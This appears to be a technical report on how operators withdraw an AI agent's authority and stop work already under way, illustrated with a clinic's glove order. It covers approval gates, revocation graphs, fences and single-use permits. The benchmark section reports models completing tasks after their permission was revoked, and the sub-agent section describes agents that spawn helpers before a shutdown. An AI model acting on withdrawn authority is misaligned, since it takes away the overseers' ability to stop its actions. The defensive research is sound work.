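A stronger method is to have the operating system block all the tool's network connections except the one to the gate. An unwrapped payment then fails with an error that somebody is likely to notice. The clinic would need another component to make the payments that the gate releases, because the tool could no longer reach the payment provider.

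Network rules don't cover a tool that writes to a shared file or passes data to another program on the same machine. Khan tested three such routes, and all of them worked when the tool was unrestricted. None worked under additional operating-system restrictions.

### What has changed in the frameworks

LangChain, which develops LangGraph, has released several updates since the version Khan tested. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, from 5 November, gives each approval request its own identifier and adds an option to refuse out-of-date answers. These changes help match a person's answer to the right request. The notes for versions 1.2.20 to 1.2.24 list no change that would hold back a parallel action.

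According to LangChain's current documentation, an interrupted step still restarts from its beginning. LangChain advises developers to put actions after the approval or in separate steps. If a separate system handles approvals, the agent should submit the job there once, save its identifier and check its status on resuming. Like Khan's repair, this keeps the decision outside the workflow.

LangGraph also has a time limit for individual steps, but only asynchronous ones, according to LangChain's changelog. A separate shutdown feature lets the current round finish before it stops the run. If the clinic used this feature while the van branch was running, the agent would still book the van.

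LangChain also offers a ready-made approval feature, described in its *human in the loop*, which has two modes. In the default batched mode, the agent pauses before running any of the calls from the model's turn, so the van booking waits with the order. The booking never needed approval, so it would presumably still go ahead once the buyer answered, even if the answer was no.

In the newer per-call mode, only the order waits and the agent books the van immediately. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. Per-call mode avoids a drawback of batched mode, which can hold up a slow call that needs no approval, according to a developer's note copied by SemanticDiff. But the change would move LangChain's default further from the first of the four expectations.

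The same documentation warns that an approval can also fail when a developer has written a rule for which calls need one, because the agent applies the rule again when it resumes. Suppose the rule requires approval for any order above the clinic's remaining budget, and someone raises the budget enough to cover the order while the buyer is deciding. The order no longer needs approval, so the agent places it even if the buyer has rejected it. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

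The other problem affects per-call mode. If a person answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run while those requests still appear pending. Answering them again runs the tools twice.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviews the controls of several frameworks, including newer releases of three that Khan tested. In OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0, blocking tools still keep running after a cancellation. CrewAI 1.15.28 lets developers run their own check before a tool call, which could include asking for approval, but the call still goes ahead after some errors in the check. *Airlock* finds no framework with a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. The review doesn't include LlamaIndex Workflows or Microsoft Agent Framework.

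## Withdrawing permission from delegated work

An agent framework can stop only the work it runs itself. Once the clinic's purchasing agent has asked the freight agent to collect the gloves, part of the job runs on the freight company's computers, under a permission that the purchasing agent passed on. The freight agent may have passed that permission on to the agent of a courier company that supplies the van. If the clinic changes its mind, somebody has to work out which of these agents lose their permission, and then stop the work they have already accepted from taking effect.

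A revocation can reach too few agents, leaving a helper running on withdrawn authority, or too many, cutting off a helper that another principal still authorises. Either error could affect the freight agent, because it also collects orders for a dental practice that buys from the same distributor.

### Grant graphs in databases

In the 1970s, database designers faced the question of who loses permission when a grant is withdrawn. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a scheme for System R, an IBM research database. A table's creator can let other users read or change it, and can choose whether they may pass that permission on. The grants form a graph in which each user is a point and each grant is an arrow from the grantor to the recipient. Every valid permission traces back along the arrows to the table's creator.

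Revoking a grant should leave the system as if the grant had never been made. Suppose A creates a table and gives X a permission, which X passes to Y. If A revokes X's permission, Y loses it too, because X would have had nothing to pass on without A's grant. The system then applies the same test to Y's grants, and so on through the graph of grants, a process called recursive revocation.

The test gets harder when X has the same permission from several people, so System R records the time of each grant. One of Griffiths and Wade's examples, slightly simplified, has these grants:

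| Time | From | To | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | X | Yes | No |
| 20 | B | X | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | X | Y | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | C | X | Yes | Yes |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave X. X can still read the table because of the grants from A and C, and can still delete rows because of C's grant. Y keeps its read permission because X already had A's grant when it passed the permission on. But Y loses its delete permission, because X passed it on at time 25 and X's only remaining grant for it, from C, came at time 30.

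System R also uses the recorded times to detect circular grants. Suppose A gives a permission to X, X gives it to Y, and Y gives it back to X. When A revokes its grant, X still appears to have a second source for the permission. If having any other grant were enough, X and Y could keep the permission indefinitely. System R removes X's grant to Y because no remaining grant to X is earlier. It then removes Y's grant back to X, followed by anything else X had granted.

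A grantor can still be surprised by what a revocation leaves in place. A may give X a permission only so that X can pass it to Y, and expect Y to lose it when A revokes the grant. If B gave X the same permission before X's grant to Y, Y keeps it, and A cannot find this out in advance. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. When A revokes a labelled grant, the system also revokes X's grants with that label, whatever other permissions X holds, unless X has the same labelled grant from an independent source.

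System R checked a user's permission the first time a transaction, a group of database commands that belong together, accessed a given table. It kept the result until the transaction ended, so revoking the permission in the meantime had no effect on that transaction. This delay matters more for agents, whose jobs can run for hours and spread over several companies.

### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

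A revoker doesn't always want recursive revocation. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* contrasts an employee who moves to another position with one who has abused their rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions that the transferred employee gave to others, but to delete those that the distrusted employee gave. For cases like the transfer, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia's *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997) added a revocation that doesn't cascade to Griffiths and Wade's model.

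Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices:

- **Propagation:** a local revocation affects only the named recipient, while a global one also affects users whose permission came through that recipient.
- **Dominance:** a weak revocation leaves other people's grants to the recipient alone. A strong one also overrides grants from anyone whose own permission depends on the revoker.
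- **Resilience:** after a deletion, somebody else can grant the permission again. A negative authorization is a standing prohibition that blocks new grants until someone lifts it.

Two options for each choice give eight schemes. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, illustrate one of them on a graph with five users. The same graph fits the glove order if the clinic also has a logistics agent:

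- clinic → purchasing agent
- purchasing agent → logistics agent
- purchasing agent → freight agent
- logistics agent → freight agent
- freight agent → courier agent

Suppose the purchasing agent revokes the freight agent's permission to book collections at the distributor's warehouse.

| Revocation | Freight agent | Courier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, local or global | Keeps the permission through the logistics agent | Keeps it |
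| Strong and local | Loses it | Keeps it |
| Strong and global | Loses it | Loses it |

A strong revocation overrides the logistics agent's grant because the logistics agent has its own permission only through the purchasing agent. It wouldn't override a grant from the dental practice, which doesn't depend on the clinic. If the freight agent has misbehaved, the clinic should probably choose a strong, global revocation with a negative authorization, so that the logistics agent can't restore the permission.

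The classification is more useful than its original definitions. Cramer and Casini describe a case in which A has authorised both B and C, and B is about to give C the same permission again. Meanwhile, A performs a strong, global deletion of B's rights. C is unaffected if the deletion comes before B's grant, but loses its access entirely if the grant comes first, even though A authorised C directly. When agents act in parallel, a difference of a few milliseconds could decide whether an agent like C can keep working.

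Cramer and colleagues found that, under Hagström and colleagues' definition of negative authorizations, a user could sometimes get access even though every chain of grants leading to that user ran through somebody who had prohibited it. A safer definition exists, but they prove that deciding who has access under it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the length of delegation chains or requiring a strict hierarchy of users makes the problem manageable. A freight agent with two unrelated customers doesn't fit into a strict hierarchy, so the length limit looks more practical for agents.

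### Removing one link with VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the grant graph to agents run by different organisations. Their graph starts from roots, the parties whose authority everyone else accepts as given. In the glove order these are the clinic and the dental practice. An agent is authorised as long as at least one unbroken chain of grants leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents that the roots can reach in graph G, revoking link e should cut off

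reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except". These are the agents that had a chain before the revocation and have none after it.

Suppose both buyers let the freight agent book collections at the warehouse, and the freight agent passes that permission to the courier agent. The purchasing agent then withdraws its grant to the freight agent. A simple cascade removes the permission from the freight agent and every agent below it. Another common approach follows the chain of grants only as far as one organisation's records go, which might mean stopping at the freight company.

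| Who authorises the freight agent | Who should lose permission | Full cascade removes | Cascade that stops at the freight company removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic and the practice | Nobody | Freight and courier agents | Freight agent |
| Only the clinic | Freight and courier agents | Freight and courier agents | Freight agent |

In the top row, both cascades disrupt the dental practice's collection. In the bottom row, the shorter cascade leaves the courier agent running after the authority it relies on has ended.

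VERA requires less of the surviving chain than a strong revocation does. The chain must avoid the revoked link but may still pass through the revoker. If the clinic's logistics agent had also authorised the freight agent, VERA would let the freight agent continue, although both grants trace back to the purchasing agent. The clinic would have to revoke both links to shut the freight agent out. VERA also ignores the order of the grants. In Griffiths and Wade's example, Y would keep the permission to delete if C's own permission was valid, because the chain from C through X to Y is intact.

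When several parties revoke links at the same time, the system has to calculate the effects jointly. If the clinic and the practice both withdraw their grants at noon, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will remove nobody, because each time the other grant still supports the freight agent. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 such combinations in random graphs, and separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. Simultaneous withdrawals are most likely in an emergency, such as after a key is stolen, when an administrator revokes many links at once.

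The distributor's warehouse also has to know that a revocation notice is correct. With VERA, the notice can carry its own evidence, which sorts all agents that had the permission into those that keep it and those that lose it. The warehouse then checks that

- each agent that keeps the permission has a signed chain of unrevoked grants from a root;
- each agent that loses it has signed a complete list of the grants it accepted, and every unrevoked grant on that list comes from another agent that is losing the permission;
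- the two groups together match a signed list of all the agents concerned.

Without the complete list in the middle step, a dishonest sender could leave out the practice's grant and make the freight agent look unauthorised. Liu and colleagues' prototype rejected all 40 attempts to do this. For a graph of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to work out who loses permission and just under half a second to verify the evidence. A service does this verification once per revocation rather than at every call.

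Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of test workflows in LangGraph and replayed withdrawals on the resulting graphs. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had a second source of permission, VERA always kept the agent and the full cascade always removed it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the full cascade removed exactly the right agents in 36% of cases, and the cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49%. VERA scored 100% only because the test used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The workflows were also the researchers' own, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real systems would make these errors.

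The rule that any one chain is enough doesn't suit every permission. If a shared collection needs the consent of both buyers, losing either consent should end the permission, but VERA would let it continue. Liu and colleagues also leave the delivery of revocation notices to other systems.

Another problem remains even when the graph is right. The clinic's cancelled order may still be in the freight agent's queue while the agent still has permission through the dental practice to collect goods at the warehouse.

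### Three confirmations and a van

Zhu and Wang construct a case in which work continues after every usual sign indicates that it has stopped. A remote worker serves two principals. While working for one, it puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages even if a program crashes, and makes a reservation with a provider. That principal then cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token and sees the local process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a worker later picks it up and turns the reservation into a real effect.

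In the glove order, the freight company has reserved a van for the $90 delivery to the clinic, and its dispatch queue holds an instruction to confirm the van. At minute 12 the clinic cancels, revokes the purchasing agent's token and shuts the agent down. All three steps succeed. At minute 15 the dispatch program reaches the instruction and confirms the van. It doesn't need the token, because the freight company accepted the instruction while the token was valid.

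Removing the freight agent altogether would prevent this but would also stop the practice's deliveries. If the agent stays, the clinic's order might continue by using the practice's permission. Zhu and Wang's protocol aims for a narrower result, which they call root-scoped quiescence: authority that one principal has withdrawn can cause no further effects, while work that others authorise continues.

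### The cut and the fences

The clinic's authority has a version number, say 7, and all work done under that authority carries the number, much like Shajari's epochs. To withdraw the authority, the clinic records a cut in a central ledger. In one indivisible step, the ledger retires version 7 and freezes two lists: the services and message channels that version 7 could reach, and the messages already sent under it. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under version 7. Authority under version 8 requires a new grant.

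The cut alone would not stop the van, because the waiting instruction already has its authority. Every service where the clinic's authority could have an effect therefore installs a fence. Each fence works like SoundGate's, but rejects all later actions under version 7 instead of only those from one cancelled run. The services can't all install their fences at the moment of the cut, so some actions will get through before the fences are in place.

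| Seconds after the cut | What happens at the freight company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The dispatch program books a porter for the clinic's delivery | Accepted, because there is no fence yet |
| 5 | The company verifies the cut and installs its fence | It rejects later actions under version 7 |
| 7 | A request for a second stop arrives, which the purchasing agent sent before the cut | Rejected |
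| 9 | The dispatch program tries to confirm the van | Rejected |

The freight company judges each action by whether it came before or after its own fence, so it doesn't have to compare its clock with the clinic's. After installing the fence, it issues a signed receipt for the porter booking. The receipt identifies the action, the authority behind it and its place before the fence. The booking stands, but it can't lead to any further action under version 7.

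### Messages in transit

Asking each company whether it has finished isn't enough, because a request may still be in transit. While the request for a second stop is on its way, the clinic's host can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the freight company can truthfully report that it has received nothing.

Each message between services therefore has a unique identifier, and each must end in exactly one of three ways: the recipient accepts it into a task that the protocol also tracks, a fence rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. If F is the frozen list of messages, S the messages that the services report sending and D those with a recorded ending, the protocol requires

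S = F = D

The comparison uses identifiers rather than totals. If the clinic's side reports one message sent and the freight company reports one settled, the totals agree even if these are different messages and one is still in transit.

### Switching to the other buyer's authority

Suppose the freight agent has also booked a van to pick up goods for both buyers from the distributor's warehouse at two o'clock. Either buyer's authority is enough for this visit, but the freight company recorded it under the clinic's authority because the clinic asked first. When the clinic withdraws its permission, the visit should still go ahead for the other buyer, the practice.

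Zhu and Wang allow this through an explicit, indivisible switch from the clinic's authority to the practice's. The practice's grant must be current and sufficient on its own. The system makes a fresh authorization decision, leaves the remaining work unchanged and issues a single-use receipt. The delivery to the clinic can't switch this way because the practice never authorized it. Changing the customer's name on the order would not help, since the protocol checks the authority actually used.

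To tell which work can switch, the system stores the smallest sets of authorities that would each be enough. For the warehouse visit these are

{clinic}, {practice}

so it can continue after losing either. If the visit were a discounted trip that needed both buyers' consent, there would be one set, {clinic, practice}, and losing the clinic would end it. This covers the case that VERA's any-chain rule gets wrong. It also resembles a labelled grant in System R, which ties a permission to one source, except that the work has a regulated way to move to another.

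### Three possible verdicts

An independent verifier collects signed reports from all the services on the frozen list and returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and all old work and messages have an acceptable recorded outcome | The freight company rejected the delivery and moved the warehouse visit to the practice |
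| Not quiescent | Some old work is still live, or an action got past a fence | The instruction to confirm the van is still open |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, though nothing proves that old work is live | The courier company doesn't answer |

Waiting longer never changes a verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent". If the courier company stays silent for a week, the verdict is still "indeterminate". Staff must stop the live job if the verdict is "not quiescent", and call the company that hasn't reported if it is "indeterminate". If there is both a known live job and a missing report, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the missing report doesn't hide the known problem.

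Only "quiescent" leads to a certificate. It means that the clinic's old authority can't produce new effects at the listed services, though the freight agent may still be busy with the practice's orders.

### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang built a reference version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as expected. In the most important comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an action before anyone tried to cancel it, acknowledged the cancellation, and then presented the action to a simulated service.

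| Controls in place | Late actions accepted | Late actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Cut and fence | 0 | 2 of 2 |

Because the work and the order of events were the same each time, the fence accounts for the difference. It also worked after a restart, and against a process whose records were loaded before the cut and so didn't include it. The two cases with missing evidence ended as "indeterminate". A separately written checker matched all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified to look internally consistent.

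The few cases tested show that cancellation and cutting off access can both fail to stop scheduled work, but they don't show how the protocol would perform across real companies. The tests ran locally, recorded "effects" as entries in a file, and used no actual MCP server, A2A agent or payment service. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never issues a false certificate, but the proof assumes conditions that real services would have to meet.

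### Unregistered paths and silent services

Above all, the frozen list has to include every path by which the clinic's authority could cause an effect. Suppose the freight company has an old, unregistered script that emails drivers the next day's trips every evening. The verifier can't detect a path that is missing from the list, so it will issue a certificate if every listed service installs its fence and reports correctly, yet the script may still send a driver to the clinic. Making the list is likely to be the hardest part in practice, much as finding every unwrapped tool is the hard part of installing SoundGate.

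The proof also assumes that each service checks every protected action against its fence, that all work carries a correct record of the authority behind it, and that nobody has compromised the ledger, the services' reports or the signing keys.

Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can certify a service that is on the list but reveals nothing. They compare two situations. In one, the courier company has no work left for the clinic. In the other, its system holds a delayed task that will send a van in an hour. If the company offers neither a complete list of its open work nor a fence, the clinic receives identical information in both situations, so any verifier must give the same answer in both, however clever it is and however many messages it exchanges. Certifying the company would be wrong in the second situation, and refusing would be needlessly strict in the first.

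Many A2A agents are opaque to the client, so the client can't verify that a withdrawal has taken effect. A company that wants its customers to be able to verify this would have to offer something more, such as a fence with signed receipts. If the courier company doesn't offer one, the clinic can still protect particular things at services that do. For example, if the payment provider installs a fence, the courier company can't collect money under the clinic's old authority, although it may still send a van.

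The protocol gives up availability for safety. A company that goes out of business or never restores its connection can block the certificate permanently. The clinic may then decide to go ahead without a certificate, knowing that the question is unresolved.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

An agent that starts other agents may end before they do. Suppose the purchasing agent has started a sub-agent to watch glove prices and order more gloves when prices fall. If the clinic shuts down the purchasing agent, or it crashes, the sub-agent may keep buying, because it may have its own process and token, but nobody will receive its reports. The grant graph doesn't show that anything has changed, because a program that ends doesn't revoke the grants it made. VERA would treat the sub-agent as authorised until someone revoked a link above it.

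The clinic should therefore make the cut before it ends the purchasing agent. After the cut, no agent can pass the old authority on, so the number of agents to deal with stops growing. If the clinic ended the purchasing agent first, the sub-agent could still use its valid authority to start further sub-agents. Zhu and Wang's threat model includes an agent that creates new sub-agents just before a shutdown. The clinic's host should also keep the list of sub-agents itself, since a list in the supervisor's memory may disappear with the supervisor.

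Tokens can depend on the original permission in the same way. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that invalidates an agent's session tokens when the user revokes the authorization behind them. As with the clinic's gateway, an intermediary holds the real credentials, so a sub-agent that works through the same intermediary would lose access when its supervisor does.

These measures work best inside one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A single organisation can reach every agent it runs. When several organisations work under common rules, none of them can reach every agent on its own, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The clinic can list its own sub-agents, but it depends on the freight company to pass a withdrawal on to the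 courier agent, and it may not know that the courier agent exists.

A short lease may be the only control that works for such an agent, because the lease expires even if no message reaches the agent. Every token derived from the clinic's grant, including the courier agent's, would have to expire no later than the grant.

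## Actions already under way when permission ends

A withdrawal of permission may reach every agent on a job and still come too late to stop some of the tasks they have started. Zhu and Wang point out that a controller can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. An accepted task may already be in a durable queue, and a task near completion may commit before the withdrawal takes effect.

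Suppose the buyer cancels the glove order at minute 12, and the clinic withdraws the purchasing agent's permission to buy. By then, five parts of the job are each at a different stage.

| Stage | In the clinic's order | What the withdrawal can still prevent | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends to order 10 more boxes | The order | Nobody outside the clinic, whose host blocks the call |
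| Submitted | A request for 20 boxes is in the distributor's queue | The order, if the distributor drops the request or checks permission before accepting it | The distributor |
| Reserved | The freight company is holding a van | The trip and most of its cost | The freight company, which has to release the van |
| Committed | The payment provider has captured $250 for the first 25 boxes, and the money will arrive tomorrow | Nothing, though the clinic can ask for a refund | The distributor, for the refund |
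| Delivered | The sales agent has read part of the delivery schedule | Further reads, but not use of the part already read | The distributor, for any limit on use |

An action can skip stages or go through them in a different order. An email may go from planned to delivered within a second, and a careful clinic reserves money in its own budget before it submits an order. The clinic's records may also be out of date, listing the 20 boxes as submitted when the distributor has already committed the order.

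### Checking permission at the commit point

For the 20 boxes, a few seconds can decide the outcome.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 min 58 s | The clinic's gateway finds the buyer's approval in force and forwards the order |
| 12 min 0 s | The clinic withdraws the approval |
| 12 min 2 s | The distributor's server enters the order |

Another check at 12 min 1 s would catch this withdrawal but would miss one that arrived between the check and the entry. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks permission and makes the effect in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the approval record while it writes the order. A withdrawal then comes either before the check, so the order fails, or after the write, so the order stands.

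The check covers more than whether the approval is still in force:

| What has to hold at the commit point | In the glove order |
|---|---|
| The grant is live | Nobody has withdrawn the buyer's approval |
| The facts behind it are current | Gloves still cost $10 a box |
| Earlier steps are complete | The stock check has finished |
| The action matches the approval | The order is for the same 20 boxes and the same address |
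| The route is still open | Nobody has cancelled the branch of the job that placed the order |

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the buyer approves the order at $10 a box, the price rises to $12, and the buyer approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. A check that tests each condition against any approval could wrongly allow the order, because the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current price, even though no approval still in force covers $12. If the buyer's manager had separately approved the order at $12, that approval would be enough by itself.

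A grant can go out of date without anyone revoking it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a case where another session changes a resource after an agent has recorded the resource's version. The service has to compare the recorded version with the current one in the same step as the write, or it can miss a change made between the comparison and the write.

Santos-Grueiro also reviewed 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval remained in effect after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user never saw. Checking that an action matches its approval may therefore matter as much as timing, though 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw.

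### Permits that cross between organisations

The clinic keeps the approval and the distributor keeps the order book, so neither can lock both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use permit, which the clinic's approval service issues just before the order. The permit covers exactly these 20 boxes at this price and has an expiry time. The distributor's server uses up the permit in the same step that it enters the order.

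If the clinic withdraws its approval before issuing the permit, no order can follow. If it withdraws the approval afterwards, the permit still works until it expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each within ε of the true time, the distributor can use the permit for at most

τ + 2ε

after the clinic issues it. For a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to one second, that is 12 seconds.

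Shorter permits reduce this exposure but may expire before a slow service can use them. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers sent requests for separate records between two cloud machines. About 97% of the requests finished in time with 100-millisecond permits, and all did with one-second permits. The machines were in the same data-centre zone, so a clinic and a distributor on different networks would probably need longer permits.

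When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded. Its change gave the record a new version number, which invalidated the other 15 permits. If the clinic tied its permit to the distributor's whole stock record, any other customer's purchase could block the order in the same way. Tying the permit to the price would avoid most of these refusals.

For the clinic to be able to revoke a permit immediately, the distributor has to check more than the permit's signature and expiry time, which don't show whether it has been revoked. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), an issued permit ends when someone uses it, someone revokes it or it expires, and whichever happens first is final. To apply this rule, the distributor's server has to check the permit's current status in the same step in which it acts.

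*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system that sits between agents and their tools and issues revocable permits. The system converts each proposed action into a standard form and hashes it. If policy allows the action, the agent receives a permit tied to that hash. The permit is valid for a set period and can be limited to one use. An operator or a policy change can revoke it before a tool uses it, but revocation does not undo completed actions.

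Fatmi argues that this avoids the gap between checking a permission and using it. That is true only if the tool validates the permit and acts in one step. The system also relies on tools to obey its decisions. In one passage, Fatmi says the tool doesn't need to validate the permit for the system to be correct, but a tool that skips this check could accept a revoked permit.

In tests on a single computer, Faramesh received a million copies of the same request from 64 workers and never executed the action twice. The results on bypassing Faramesh are less clear. Fatmi reports that the tools rejected every attempt to act without a valid permit, but also gives a coverage figure of 99.93%, which by the paper's definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempts succeeded without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults that the test program deliberately introduced.

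Withdrawing permissions early also leaves late actions with fewer to use. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives coding agents temporary permissions for one part of a task. In the main example, an agent needs to edit a second file while it passes a new setting through a program. PORTICO issues a handle (a reference that works only for that file and purpose) and cancels it when the tests pass. The agent can't extend the permission by writing that it is still working, because PORTICO relies only on trusted events, such as a test result.

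PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after the part of the task it covered had ended, while an otherwise identical system that didn't withdraw permissions allowed all ten. But the test handled only one request at a time. If a call is already running when its permission ends, the software has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

### When the service does not take part

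*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) allows two designs for an irreversible action. Either one trusted component checks the permit, uses it up and performs the action in a single transaction, or the recipient redeems the permit before acting. If the distributor supports neither design, the clinic can check permission as the order leaves its gateway, but the order may then wait in the distributor's queue for minutes without another check.

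The clinic can shorten that gap by keeping orders in its own queue until they are needed. It can also choose a payment provider that holds the money and collects it only after a second request, which the clinic's gateway can block. Otherwise, the clinic relies on its agent to detect the change and stop.

Santos-Grueiro tested how well this works by giving five models 18 tasks in which permission lasted only while an approval and its conditions remained valid. In each task, the approval or one of the conditions changed before the agent finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task without permission.

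| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | A tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The "no notice" column partly reflects the design of the test, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. The more worrying result is that only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently used the status tool, which could have revealed the change.

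A notice helps only if it arrives before the agent acts. Qwen failed 15 times after a notice, 12 of them because it had sent the final request together with the preparation. When a service checked permission itself, none of these actions went through.

An agent can continue its job after a service refuses one of its actions. In another test, agents fixed software bugs and lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 releases from the GPT and Claude models after permission was revoked. A service that also checked permission published none, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

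### Two helpers and one permitted item

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. If the clinic wants a single blood-pressure monitor, each helper can buy one without exceeding its own limit, and the clinic gets two.

The indivisible reservation that protects a shared spending limit also prevents this, because once helper A has reserved the purchase, helper B cannot reserve it again. The reservation has to cover the whole task, because checking each helper's own limit, even correctly, would still allow two purchases.

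If helper A fails to buy the monitor, the host should release the reservation so that helper B can try. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a draft standard, splits the process into two exchanges. In the first, the enforcement point requests permission, and the decision point reserves the budget and issues a permit. In the second, the enforcement point must report the outcome exactly once, as "success", "failure", "timeout" or "not attempted". Without this report, the decision point can't determine whether the money is still available.

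An enforcement point that requests permits but never reports back could reserve the whole budget without buying anything. To prevent this, a permit can have a deadline, after which the decision point cancels it, records the expiry and releases the money.

### A request that may have succeeded

Suppose the purchasing agent sends an order for 20 boxes and receives no answer. The request may have been lost, or the distributor may have accepted it but its reply was lost. If the clinic then withdraws permission, the agent cannot try again, but the clinic still does not know whether the distributor accepted the first order.

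Conventional software handles timeouts by reusing the operation's identifier on every retry, so a distributor that has already processed order 17 doesn't ship it twice. This method, like SoundGate's keys, works only if the retry carries the same identifier.

An agent may instead make a new plan. As Zhou and Zhang note, it can change the arguments, split the request or switch tools, and the new attempt lacks the old identifier. The purchasing agent might place two orders of ten boxes if it thinks the larger order failed because stock was low. The distributor would see two new orders, and Faramesh's hash wouldn't match them to the original either, because the quantity has changed. If the agent turns to another supplier, that supplier has no record of the first request.

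Zhou and Zhang recommend counting the item as possibly bought until someone establishes what happened. The clinic's host could apply this as a rule for every new order:

bought + reserved + unresolved + new ≤ limit

If the limit is 20 boxes and 20 are unresolved, the host refuses an order for ten more because it would bring the total to 30. Without the unresolved entry, two new orders of ten would both pass, and the clinic could receive 40 boxes. The limit has to describe what the clinic needs, such as "20 boxes of gloves", or the agent could avoid it by switching from nitrile to vinyl.

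To find out whether the first attempt succeeded, the clinic has to ask the distributor about that order or obtain a receipt. Duplicate detection alone may not show this, since a service can ignore a repeated request without reporting what happened to the original. Saha likewise forbids an enforcement point from retrying an action whose outcome is uncertain unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. If the service accepts an identifier, Saha recommends deriving it from the permit. In the next draft, Saha (2026) adds that the permit's own number must not serve as a credential at the service.

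AADP's deadline seems to conflict with this caution. Suppose the clinic's gateway pays $200 and crashes before it can report the payment. When the deadline passes, the decision point releases the $200, and the agent can spend it again. Saha describes unreported permits as holding money that no action ever spent, but a payment can go through without being reported. It would be safer to release the money only after confirming with the payment provider that no payment was made.

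### What the other side has already read

When the clinic closes its delivery schedule, the sales agent can't read any more of it, but the part it has already read may remain in the model's conversation, the agent's stored notes and a summary for the warehouse. Cancelling a handle in PORTICO likewise leaves what the agent has read in its context. According to Wei and Xiong, no access-control system can guarantee the recall of information already delivered.

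Limits on later use can still prevent the information from spreading. In Wei and Xiong's model, each piece of data has a label that records its restrictions, and anything derived from several pieces inherits all their labels:

λ(f(v₁, …, vₙ)) = λ(v₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(vₙ)

where λ gives the label, f is any processing, such as a summary, and ⊔ combines the restrictions. If the sales agent puts the clinic's delivery times and the freight company's prices into one message, the message inherits the restrictions on both. Before it leaves, an enforcement point checks whether the recipient may receive data with that label. A rule that only the warehouse may receive delivery times would then block a message to a market research firm, even if the sales agent had reworded them.

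This protection ends wherever software drops the label or releases data without checking the label. The distributor's systems would have to keep the label attached and check it before each release, and the clinic can't see inside those systems. Labels can also cause harmless messages to be blocked, because once a model has read the schedule, a strict system may treat everything the model writes as derived from it.

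Asking the distributor to delete its copy is worthwhile, but the clinic can't verify the deletion. The most reliable control is to disclose less. If the schedule service had returned a single delivery slot instead of the week's schedule, the distributor would have had little to delete.

### Compensation

After an action has committed, the clinic can try to compensate with a new action that offsets it, such as requesting a refund. Saha treats compensation as best-effort recovery. The recipient of a payment may already have moved the money, a correction can't unsend an email, and restoring a database doesn't affect copies that people have read.

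AADP therefore requires a person's approval before an agent takes an action in its "auto" class if no way to reverse the action is on record. Saha also advises against counting an action as reversible if reversing it depends on a party outside the organisation's control. By that standard, paying the distributor is irreversible, because the distributor would have to agree to take the gloves back. The clinic could instead put small purchases in the class that runs automatically within a budget, so that the budget limits the loss even if no refund is given.

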